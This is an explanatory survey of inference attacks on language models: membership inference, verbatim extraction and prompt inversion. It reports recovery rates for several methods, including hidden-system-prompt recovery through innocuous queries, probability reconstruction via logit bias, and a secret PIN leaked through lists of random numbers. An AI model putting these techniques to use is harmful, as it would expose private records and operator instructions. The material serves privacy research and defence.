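# Inferring private data from language model outputs, and whether model ensembles prevent it

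## What outputs can reveal and how leakage is measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations use these models on private material. A model may have been trained on confidential documents, or a service's operator may add such documents to the text the model receives with each question. In both cases the replies depend on the material, so a person who studies the replies can sometimes work out what it was. Methods for doing this are called inference attacks. One proposed defence is an ensemble, in which several models, or several differently prompted copies of one model, answer the same question and the operator releases only what they agree on or their average.

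A hospital might run a question-answering service for doctors in its region. When a doctor types a question, software finds the four closest matches in a database of 10,000 patient records and puts them in the prompt (the text the model works from) before the question. The doctor sees only the answer. One of the records belongs to Ana, who has sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. An attacker is anyone who tries to learn data they weren't given from the outputs, and sometimes from the probabilities behind them. A record is one unit of private data, such as Ana's note. A member record is one that was in the training set or the prompt.

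### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The simplest rule for picking is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives the same output every time for the same input (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The common alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The program divides the scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax, and a low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely.

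Suppose the hospital's model has reached the words "the patient was started on" and four continuations are possible: prednisone with probability 0.50, methotrexate with 0.30, antibiotics with 0.15 and insulin with 0.05. Greedy decoding outputs prednisone. Sampling outputs methotrexate about three times in ten. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of prednisone rises to 0.68 and that of insulin falls below 0.01. All four probabilities depend on everything earlier in the prompt, including Ana's note.

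The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt *p* and a passage *y* of ℓ tokens,

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p,\, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the passage before position *t*. Products of this kind shrink fast. Fifty tokens at 0.9 each give about half a percent, so somebody sampling over and over would expect the exact passage once in roughly 200 tries. Fifty tokens at 0.5 each would in practice never appear.

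Researchers usually work with the logarithm of these probabilities. The average negative logarithm over a text is its loss, and a low loss means the model predicted the text well. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower the loss on the training text. Training text therefore tends to have a somewhat lower loss than similar text from elsewhere, and many attacks are based on this difference.

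### What an interface returns

An attacker's chances depend on how much of this calculation the service returns with its reply. The hospital could return only the text, or only the chosen label if the service sorts cases ("refer" or "do not refer"). It could also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step, or of every token in the vocabulary. Access to the weights themselves goes further still, and *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) calls this white-box access. An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access.

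Smith and colleagues assumed that a black-box attacker could obtain or estimate token probabilities, and hence the loss. Commercial interfaces now often withhold these probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, users could request log-probabilities only with the model's reasoning switched off, and *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to OpenAI's current models, lists them as unsupported. Anthropic's interface that imitates OpenAI's ignores such requests and leaves the field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. By contrast, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, describes a Google interface that returns the log-probability of each chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can see all the probabilities and decide which to pass on.

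The levels overlap, because a caller can sometimes recover probabilities that an interface withholds. Some interfaces let the caller add a bias to a token's score. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, point out that the smallest bias that makes a token the top choice equals the gap between its score and the highest score. A caller can find that bias for each token by binary search and rebuild the whole distribution from an interface that returns only the top token. Where the service samples its replies, a caller can also estimate probabilities by repeating a question many times and counting how often each reply appears. Withholding probabilities means an attack needs more queries, sometimes far more, but the text still leaks the information.

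### Where the private data sits

Private data can enter a model at two stages of training. Pre-training uses very large collections of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set, which Smith and colleagues note is more likely to contain material never meant for the public. Both stages leave traces of their data in the weights. If the hospital had fine-tuned a model on its 10,000 notes, it could not simply remove Ana's note afterwards, because the parameters are a complex mixture of the whole training set (Oualha, 2025, *SoK*).

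Private data can also be in the prompt. The prompt may contain worked examples that show the model how to do a task (in-context learning) or documents retrieved by a search step. Most services also silently add the operator's instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. None of this changes the weights. If the hospital deletes Ana's note from the database, later prompts will not contain it. The user's own text is private too, but it is at risk only when somebody else sees the reply. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) records membership attacks on fine-tuning data, examples in prompts and retrieval databases.

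Retrieval makes it easier for an attacker to get a particular record into the prompt. The hospital's service picks the four records closest to the question, so an attacker who types something resembling Ana's note will very probably pull the note into the prompt, provided the database holds it. If the service picked records at random, the note would appear in one prompt in 2,500. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) base their attacks on this property and observe that even a reworded version of a record is likely to retrieve the original.

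### Three kinds of attack

Membership inference means deciding from outputs whether a given record was in the training set or the prompt. The attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it, and wants one bit of information. That bit can be sensitive. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a medical tool that serves a single disease, where learning that a person's notes are in the tool's data reveals their diagnosis.

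Researchers define a successful attack using a game between a challenger, who holds the data, and an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines one version of the game as follows.

1. The challenger draws a set of records from some population and trains a model on them. For the hospital, filling the database takes the place of training.
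2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads it picks a record from the set, and on tails it draws a fresh record from the same population that is not in the set.
3. The challenger hands the record to the attacker without revealing the coin.
4. The attacker queries the model, may draw further records from the population for comparison, and guesses heads or tails.
5. The attacker wins if the guess matches the coin.

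The phrase "from the same population" in step 2 matters because the attacker could otherwise win without using the model. For example, if every record in the database dated from 2024 and every fresh one from 2026, the attacker could tell them apart by their dates.

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data verbatim or nearly verbatim. The attacker does not need to have the record beforehand. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorization. A text is extractably memorized if an attacker without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. It is discoverably memorized if the model, given the true beginning of a training example, produces the true continuation. An auditor who has the training data can use the second test to find memorized text, including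 text that a real attacker would never find.

Matching words alone do not meet either standard. "Blood pressure 120 over 80" appears in many notes, and a model could produce it without having trained on Ana's note. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) requires a match close and long enough that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) require the model to generate the training text with a higher probability than comparable text that was never in the training set. Their extreme case is a prompt that contains a passage and an instruction to repeat it. A capable model copies training text and new text equally well, so the copy is not evidence of memorization. If the hospital's service repeats Ana's note from its own prompt, it still violates her privacy, but it does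 not leak the model's training data.

Prompt inversion means reconstructing a hidden prompt from the outputs it produced. An attacker can also ask the service to print its instructions, but operators try to block such requests. Inversion uses outputs that look harmless. Morris and colleagues study the problem in its simplest form, recovering the preceding tokens from only the probabilities for the next token. They train a second model on many pairs of prompts and resulting probabilities, so that it learns to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities. An attacker who has only replies could pursue the same aim. For the hospital, success would mean recovering the operator's instructions and perhaps some of the patient records beside them.

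The attacks can also be combined. An attacker can have a model generate a lot of text, then use membership inference to pick out the parts that came from training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) therefore groups both with other attacks that use a model to recover information about its training data.

### Scoring a membership attack

A membership attack gives each record a score and classifies the record as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

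AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member record scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Carlini and colleagues object that it averages over thresholds no attacker would use. Suppose the hospital's region has 100,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are in a particular disease database. An attack with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would still wrongly name 990 people. Even if it also found all 1,000 members, about half the people it named would not be in the database.

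AUC can be very misleading. Suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 member records and 1,000 non-member records. The first identifies ten members with certainty, including Ana, and scores all other records at random. Its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505. The second identifies 200 non-members with certainty and scores all other records at random, so its AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6.

| | AUC | Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
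|---|---|---|
| Recognises ten members | 0.505 | about 11 of 1,000 |
| Recognises 200 non-members | 0.600 | about 1 of 1,000 |

The first attack's AUC is barely distinguishable from that of guessing, yet the attack has exposed ten patients beyond doubt. The second has a much better AUC but has exposed nobody, because guessing would also find about one member in a thousand at that false-positive rate. A low AUC alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence protects everyone. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent or less. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats this as the convention in recent work and gives AUC only as a supplement.

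### Ensembles

An ensemble's component models are either different models or copies of one model with different prompts. Aggregation is the rule that turns their outputs into one released answer.

How the operator distributes the private data matters as much as the rule. In a split ensemble, each private record goes to only one component model. For example, the hospital could divide its 10,000 records into five sets of 2,000 and let each of five copies search one set. Oualha describes a similar arrangement, in which sub-models train on separate portions of the data and a majority vote combines their outputs, although its purpose is to make data easier to delete. In a shared-data ensemble, every component model works from the same private records, as when five different models all search the full database.

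Averaging takes the mean of the component models' probabilities. Voting counts how many component models rank each answer first. Suppose the hospital has a split ensemble and only the third copy can retrieve Ana's note. On a question close to her case, that copy gives methotrexate a probability of 0.90, while the other four give it 0.05 and rank prednisone first. The average for methotrexate is 0.22, well above the 0.05 it would have been without her note. The vote is four to one for prednisone, and if the hospital releases only the winning answer, the output doesn't show the third copy's vote. In a shared-data ensemble, all five copies could favour methotrexate, which is the main reason to distinguish the two kinds of ensemble.

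### Differential privacy

Attack scores measure leakage against the attacks somebody has tried. Differential privacy limits what any attack could achieve. Let *M* be a randomised procedure that takes a set of records and produces an output, such as the hospital's whole pipeline from database to answer. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *E* of possible outputs,

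$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

*D* is the database with Ana's note, and *D′* is the same database without it. The inequality must also hold with the two swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which her note can change the probability of any answer. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. Delta (δ) is the extra probability allowed beyond that limit. It has to be tiny, because a service that published one randomly chosen note in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1 in 10,000.

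Ordinary sampling is also random, but it does not meet the definition in any useful way. If a rare drug name has probability 0.3 with Ana's note in the prompt and one in a million without it, the ratio is 300,000, so ε must be at least 12.6 when δ = 0. Procedures with a useful guarantee usually limit each record's influence and then add noise.

The guarantee translates directly into the language of membership attacks. By a bound restated in *That which we call private* (2019), no membership test on the output can have a true-positive rate above $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus δ. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives a companion limit, for δ = 0, on how sure an attacker can become. Working both out for an attacker who starts at even odds gives these ceilings:

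| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Greatest certainty that Ana is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% |
| 8 | no limit | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks may be far less successful. But in theory a guarantee with ε = 8 rules out very little, so the value of ε matters more than the statement that a system is differentially private.

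An operator can apply the guarantee to a model's weights during training or only to the outputs the model releases, which is called private prediction. In private prediction, every answer uses up some of a privacy budget, the total leakage that the guarantee allows. By the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, so a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each come to ε = 10. The definition covers one record, so if Ana has five notes in the database, a guarantee of ε = 1 per note weakens to ε = 5 for Ana as a person.

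## Experiments that recover hidden prompts from replies

Prompt inversion means reconstructing a hidden prompt from a model's output. Researchers have tried it with the full token probabilities, with the model's weights, and with only the text of the replies. How well it works depends mostly on which of these the attacker has.

Results also depend on how success is defined. Exact recovery is the share of hidden prompts that an attack reproduces token for token. Recovery of meaning is a looser standard. Some researchers measure it by asking another language model whether the original and the reconstruction would produce similar replies. Others compute an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and report the cosine similarity of the two lists, here on a scale up to 100.

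*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) argues that someone who wants to copy a rival's app needs only the meaning of its prompt. For Ana, the wording matters more. "A patient with an inflammatory disease takes a steroid" is close in meaning to her note but doesn't identify her, whereas her name and date of birth would. Cosine similarity can also be high for poor reconstructions. In the paper's tests, reconstructions from queries designed to make a model reveal its prompt scored 85.8 on average, though none was exact.

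### Recovery from token probabilities

In 2023, Morris and colleagues built the first inverter that works from probabilities. They targeted Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The inverter, a much smaller model, takes the probability Llama 2 gives each token of coming right after the hidden prompt, and writes out a guess at the prompt. After training on about 2.3 million instructions, it reproduced 27 percent of the prompts held back for testing. On two other collections, it reproduced 11 percent of programming requests and 6 percent of conversational prompts.

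A model's probabilities for the next token can reveal information about the text before it. Morris and colleagues tested this by replacing one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then comparing the next-token probabilities further on. The swap still changed the probabilities many words later, mostly those of very unlikely tokens. The inverter, which reconstructs prompts from these probabilities, relied on the unlikely tokens too, and its reconstructions were poor unless it received nearly the whole list. Someone who sees only sampled text almost never sees such tokens, and a version of the inverter that worked from a single text reply recovered no prompt exactly.

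In one case, the inverter recovered the sentence structure of a hidden question but got the names wrong. The question was about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, and the reconstruction was the same kind of question about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A similar error on a patient record would get the names wrong, and those are the sensitive part.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), a method that uses the probabilities from many steps of the reply. The amount of data was an obstacle, since 32 steps of Llama 2's output come to about a million numbers, but nearly all of them are redundant.

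At each step, the network condenses the text so far into a hidden state *h*, a vector of *D* numbers. It then computes the score of each token *i* by multiplying *h* with a fixed vector $w_i$ that belongs to the token. *D* is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary size *V* runs to tens or hundreds of thousands, so a few thousand numbers determine all the scores. Softmax complicates this slightly, because it divides everything by a common total. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the total:

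$$\log p_i - \log p_V = (w_i - w_V)\cdot h$$

Here token *V*, the last in the vocabulary, is the reference point. Every other token gives one linear equation in the *D* unknown entries of *h*. If *D* of these equations are independent, the differences on the left contain the same information as *h*, in different coordinates. Geometrically, the model's outputs fill only a *D*-dimensional subspace of a much larger space.

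In a toy model where *h* is a single number, the ratio of two words' probabilities determines all the other ratios. Suppose the scores for prednisone, methotrexate and insulin are 3*h*, 2*h* and *h*. If prednisone is twice as probable as methotrexate, then *h* is the logarithm of 2, so methotrexate is also twice as probable as insulin.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the compression reduces the probabilities an attacker needs at each step from 100,277 to about 4,600. An attacker can therefore read 21 steps with fewer probabilities than one step used to require. As the model writes one reply to the hidden prompt, PILS records these probabilities, compresses them at each step, and passes the whole sequence to a trained inverter. Later steps help because they often reflect parts of the prompt that the reply's opening didn't. In one example, the inverter could recover the hidden word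 "afraid" only after the reply contained "fear".

On Llama 2 Chat, the version of Llama 2 trained for conversation, the share of prompts recovered exactly rose from 24 percent with one step to 51 percent with 64. The largest gain came on programming requests, a kind of prompt that the inverter had not trained on. PILS recovered 60 percent of these exactly, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method, Zhang and colleagues' text-only approach. The best earlier method based on probabilities recovered 8 percent.

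PILS did worse in other tests, recovering 13 percent of the conversational prompts, and 33 percent of ordinary test prompts when the target was the newer Llama 3. System prompts were much harder still. A score for token overlap fell from 89 out of 100 on ordinary prompts to between 34 and 38 on two public collections of system prompts. Nazir and colleagues think this is likely because developers train chat models not to reveal such instructions.

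The attack also needs unusual access. PILS uses a few thousand probabilities at each step, but an interface like Google's returns only those of the 20 most likely tokens. The attacker would have to find the rest through the bias setting that some interfaces offer, and Nazir and colleagues note that an operator can block this by removing the setting. If the hospital returns only text and offers no such setting, an outside attacker cannot use PILS against it.

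### Search with the model's weights

A trained inverter always produces a guess, and nothing in the guess itself shows whether it is right. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead look for a prompt that reproduces the observed output. Trying every prompt is hopeless, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, search more cleverly with an algorithm called SODA:

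1. Fill every position of the unknown prompt with an even blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Run the model on this blend and measure the gap between its output probabilities and the observed ones.
3. Compute how a small change to each part of the blend would affect the gap, and adjust the blend to shrink it.
4. Replace each position's blend with its strongest token and check whether this real prompt reproduces the output. If it does, stop.
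5. Otherwise continue, and from time to time restart from a random blend in case the search is stuck.

Given the full probabilities for one output token, SODA recovered 79.5 percent of random strings of one to ten tokens from TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The best existing method recovered 20 percent. SODA did better on natural text, recovering 88 percent of Reddit comments and 96 percent of stories like those in the model's training data. With several restarts, it recovered natural sequences of up to 17 tokens. Every prompt that reproduced the full probabilities in these tests was the true one, so a match is very strong evidence that the recovered prompt is correct.

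Prompt length is the main limit on recovery. On TinyStories-33M, the success rate was 98.5 percent for strings of five tokens and 14 percent for strings of ten. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the largest model tested, it was 42 percent at five tokens and zero at nine. A full search on that model took about 25 minutes per prompt. The attacker must specify the prompt's length in advance or repeat the search for every plausible length.

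Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on 5,000 synthetic messages, each 15 to 24 tokens long and containing personal details. It recovered no message in full, but it found 139 tokens of private information, including parts of passwords and identity card numbers. These were less than 1 percent of the private tokens present. The hospital's prompt holds four patient records and would be hundreds of tokens long, so the current version of SODA poses little threat to it.

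The experiments also measured how much each piece of output information helps recover the input. The following rates are for random inputs of one to three tokens on TinyStories-33M.

| Probabilities revealed at each step | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Most likely token | 1.6% | 26% | 69% |
| Top 5 | 20% | 67% | 88% |
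| Top 100 | 92% | 97% | 93% |

Revealing a single probability at each step quadruples the success rate for a reply of 100 tokens. The first row also contradicts Morris and colleagues' earlier claim that returning only text and setting the temperature to zero was the one foolproof protection. SODA's text-only search assumes those settings, and it still recovered one in six of these tiny inputs. But the settings do offer substantial protection, because the search recovered only 3.6 percent of strings of up to ten tokens.

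### Recovery from text alone

Most outsiders see a model's text but not the probabilities behind it. Zhang and colleagues compensated by collecting many replies. Their method, output2prompt, samples 64 replies to the same hidden prompt at a high temperature, so that the replies differ. A trained inverter encodes each reply separately and then writes one prompt from all the encodings. Because the replies are encoded separately, computation grows in proportion to their number, rather than with the square of their number as in a standard design.

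On Llama 2 Chat, output2prompt recovered 21 percent of prompts exactly, and the average cosine similarity between recovered and actual prompts was 96.7. On the original Llama 2, which lacks the conversational training, it recovered 41 percent exactly. It needed only 30,000 training prompts. On prompts from two other collections, it recovered almost none exactly, though cosine similarity stayed above 80.

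To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues used four harmless requests, such as asking the service for 16 short sentences that describe it, and collected 64 short outputs in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that the original and reconstructed prompts would produce similar replies for 99 percent of a set of synthetic system prompts, and for 66 percent of a small set of real ones from OpenAI's GPT Store. The wording of the real ones hardly matched. A filter that screens for suspicious queries won't catch these requests because they look like normal use. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may not reproduce worked examples inside a prompt exactly. The hospital's patient records would presumably be hard to recover for the same reason.

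Later methods need fewer replies. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) uses five and trains no inverter. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses only one reply to recover a user's prompt and eight to recover a system prompt. Its method is based on the idea that a model that turns prompts into replies has already learned most of what is needed to recover prompts from replies.

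One method leaves the target model unchanged and trains only an encoder, which converts a reply into vectors that the model can take as input in place of text. The model then generates the prompt from these vectors. The encoder first learns to produce similar vectors for different replies to the same prompt, and is then trained on pairs of replies and prompts. The attacker reads only the text of replies but must have the model's weights, so the method works only against models that anyone can download, or for an insider with access to the weights.

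The method recovered an average of 10.4 percent of user prompts exactly across eight collections, compared with 4.0 percent for output2prompt. It recovered only two of 500 system prompts (0.4 percent) exactly, but GPT-4o judged 94 percent to match in meaning. In a separate test on user prompts, raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered exact recovery only from 6.9 to 4.6 percent. Ye and colleagues also point out that no method can tell from the reply alone which prompt was used when different prompts produce the same reply, as "3−1" and "1+1" both produce "2".

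In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) infer a prompt from one reply, without needing the target model's weights. They train a model to write backwards, using what they call previous-token prediction. The target model first writes a 256-token continuation from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They reverse these sequences, train a new model on them from scratch, then fine-tune it on 400 real prompts and the target's replies to them. To attack, they give this model a reversed reply, and it continues backwards into a guess at the prompt that came before it.

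Against Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, the method's reported "exact match" score was 64.8 on 100 test prompts, compared with 25.4 for output2prompt. This score is probably the average share of tokens that were right in each prompt. It can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, because each of those would score 100 for overlapping tokens, which would put the average overlap at 64.8 or higher, and the reported average is 63.6. Many prompts scored close to perfect, so the method often gets very near the original wording. Its cosine similarity was slightly lower than output2prompt's, at 86 against 89. When the replies came from Llama 2 Chat, the method's "exact match" score dropped to 17, but its cosine similarity only fell to 84.

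The researchers used different target models and test prompts, so the figures below show what each method has achieved but don't rank them.

| Method | What the attacker has | Replies needed | Exact recovery | Recovery of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All probabilities for one token | None beyond that token | 27% | Cosine similarity 95 |
| PILS, Nazir and colleagues | A few thousand probabilities per step | One, of up to 64 steps | 51%, or 60% for programming requests | Not reported |
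| SODA, Skapars and colleagues | Weights and all probabilities for one token | None beyond that token | 79.5% of random strings up to ten tokens | Cosine similarity 94 |
| output2prompt, Zhang and colleagues | Text | 64 | 21% | Cosine similarity 97 |
| Ye and colleagues, user prompts | Text and weights | One | 10.4% | 74% judged similar |
| Ye and colleagues, system prompts | Text and weights | Eight | 0.4% | 94% judged similar |
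| Previous-token prediction, Suhail and colleagues | Text | One | No comparable figure | Cosine similarity 86 |

### A secret PIN and lists of random numbers

The text-based methods benefit from replies on the same subject as the prompt. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a secret is safe as long as no reply mentions it or hints at it. They did this by asking for something unrelated to the secret.

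The system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a downloadable model, contained a four-digit PIN and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked the model to reply with only ten different random even integers between 0 and 9999. The model sampled at temperature 1 with its reasoning mode off, so the list was the entire reply.

The attacker has a copy of the model and knows the wording of the system prompt apart from the PIN. To test a candidate PIN *s*, the attacker inserts it into the prompt, runs the copy over the list that the service returned, and reads off the probability of each token in the list. The copy doesn't generate anything new. The score of the candidate is the average log-probability,

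$$\ell(y; s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid \text{prompt with } s,\; y_{<t})$$

where *y* is the list and *T* its length in tokens. With several lists, the attacker adds up the scores and picks the candidate with the highest total. This works because a different PIN in the prompt makes some numbers slightly more likely and others slightly less.

In the simplest test, the hidden prompt contained one of four PINs or no password. Bhardwaj and colleagues generated 50 lists for each of these five possibilities. From a single list, the attacker picked the right possibility in 193 of 250 trials (77.2 percent), compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

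Copying doesn't explain the result. The PIN appeared in only about 2 percent of the lists, and accuracy stayed above 73 percent after the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit.

The harder test allowed all 10,000 PINs. The researchers used only lists that had passed the strict filter, and they chose the number of lists by trying the attack on 12 PINs:

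| Lists observed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN ranked first | 0% | 0% | 25% | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| PIN in the top five | 0% | 8% | 25% | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Each PIN accounts for about 8 percentage points, so the dips at 10 and 30 lists amount to one or two PINs. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose to use about 20 lists and then attacked 50 new PINs. They recovered 24 exactly, whereas a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. The true PIN was among the top five candidates for 36 of them and among the top ten for 42. These figures may understate the leak because the researchers did not score every possible PIN, which would have taken 200,000 runs of the model at 20 lists each. They scored a pool of roughly 300 promising candidates, and in four cases the pool did not include the true PIN.

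Telling the model to keep the secret out of its answers helped only partly. In a repeat of the five-way test, accuracy was 79 percent with the ordinary instruction. It fell to 60 percent when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, and to 44 percent, still more than twice the rate of guessing, when the prompt warned of an audit for leaks. The network's internal activity may explain why instructions have limited effect. As the model began its list, a simple classifier could read the PIN's first digit from that activity with 98 percent accuracy.

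The leak did disappear when the output was predictable. When the user asked for integers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and accuracy fell to exactly 20 percent. The researchers also added random noise to the scores of the tokens that make up numbers. Recovery dropped from four of six PINs to one, and to none with stronger noise. But the runs with noise used a lower-precision copy of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

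The attack assumes that the attacker has the weights of the model that produced the lists. When the researchers scored Qwen's lists with Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo-2-7B instead, accuracy was much lower than with Qwen's own weights. A service built on a secret model is therefore much safer from this attack than one built on a publicly downloadable model. Phi and OLMo also leaked less than Qwen when attacked with their own weights. The attack recovered one of six PINs from Phi and none from OLMo, although it beat guessing on both when there were only seven possibilities.

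The hospital might well run a downloadable model so patient data never leaves its machines. An attacker could then try the names of the region's 100,000 patients in place of the 10,000 PINs. Nobody has shown that this would work. The PIN and the requested lists both consisted of digits, so the PIN probably had an unusually strong influence on the lists, and Bhardwaj and colleagues leave longer secrets and ordinary prose to future work. Their result does mean the hospital cannot show that replies are safe just by checking that none contains a patient's name.

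### How evidence adds up over replies

A single list of ten random numbers was never enough to identify the PIN among 10,000 possibilities, but 20 lists were enough about half the time. Identifying one of 10,000 PINs takes about 13.3 bits of information, so each of the 20 lists has to supply only about two-thirds of a bit on average, and someone reading a list would notice nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary words. Suppose the hospital's service mentions lung scans in 30 percent of its replies to a question when Ana's note is in the prompt, and in 25 percent when it is not. If an attacker starts at even odds, one reply that mentions a scan raises the probability that the note is there to 55 percent. Over 20 replies, the attacker expects six mentions with the note and five without, which is too small a difference to rely on. Over 1,000 replies, the expected counts are 300 and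 250, and an attacker who saw 300 mentions could put the odds at about 600 to 1 that the note was there. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows both percentages, which in practice would require a copy of the system or many comparison queries. Attacks that detect worked examples in a prompt can use the same kind of calculation.

Repeating a question helps only if the replies differ, so it adds nothing under greedy decoding, although a new question still can. Even varied replies eventually stop helping a given method. When output2prompt used 256 replies instead of 64, the overlap with the true wording barely changed and cosine similarity fell slightly. This may be because the inverter was trained on 64 replies at a time, not because the additional replies held no further information.

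To limit the leak, an operator therefore has to consider all the replies an attacker can collect, including those pooled by several people. Checking each reply separately will miss the leak, because no single reply needs to look suspicious. Releasing only what an ensemble agrees on does not remove the problem if every component model has the same prompt, because the agreed answer still depends on that prompt. The attacker gains certainty by adding up log-probabilities across replies. A privacy budget limits this directly, because epsilon caps how much any one record can contribute to that sum with each reply.

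## Experiments that test whether a text was used in training

Most membership attacks on trained models check whether the model's loss on a text is lower than expected. Researchers long disagreed about whether this works on large language models, mainly because many tests were faulty. Better tests now show that training on a text once, among billions of words, usually leaves too faint a trace to identify it. Fine-tuning on a small collection leaves a much stronger trace.

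Suppose for this section that the hospital has fine-tuned a model on its 10,000 notes instead of searching them for each question. An attacker has a copy of Ana's note and wants to know whether the model was trained on it.

### How the attacks score a text

The simplest attack labels a text a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. But loss depends mostly on how predictable a text is. A routine discharge letter that the model never trained on might have a loss of 1.2, while Ana's unusual note, which it did train on, has a loss of 2.0. With a threshold between these values, the attack would label the letter a member and the note a non-member.

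A reference model helps to correct for this. It is a similar model that did not train on the text *x*, and the attacker subtracts one loss *L* from the other:

$$S(x) = L_{\text{reference}}(x) - L_{\text{target}}(x)$$

If the reference model's losses are 1.25 on the letter and 2.6 on Ana's note, the scores are 0.05 and 0.6, and Ana's note now ranks higher. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) also describes corrections that need less computation because they don't use a reference model. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size. Another, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, because a text the model wasn't trained on is more likely to contain very improbable ones.

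The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced along with the membership game, uses many reference models:

1. Train each reference model on a random half of a large pool of texts, so that about half the models train on any given text.
2. Compute every model's loss on the text in question.
3. Fit one probability curve to the losses of the models that trained on the text and another to the losses of those that didn't.
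4. Compare how probable the target model's loss is under the two curves.

An attacker may need to train dozens or hundreds of models to learn how much the loss on a particular text varies by chance.

All these scores need token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, use repeated sampling instead. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the attacker gives the model the beginning of a text, samples many continuations, and measures how many short word sequences they share with the true continuation. In the paper's tests, the method did about as well as the best attacks with fuller access.

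Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, tested a text-only attack on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. On average, it identified 42 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Such results are hard to interpret because the developers of these models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't draw members and non-members at random from the same known collection.

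### Why the evidence was disputed

Many early benchmarks labeled text from before a model's training cutoff as member text and text from after it as non-member text. This breaks the membership game's rule that both groups must come from the same population.

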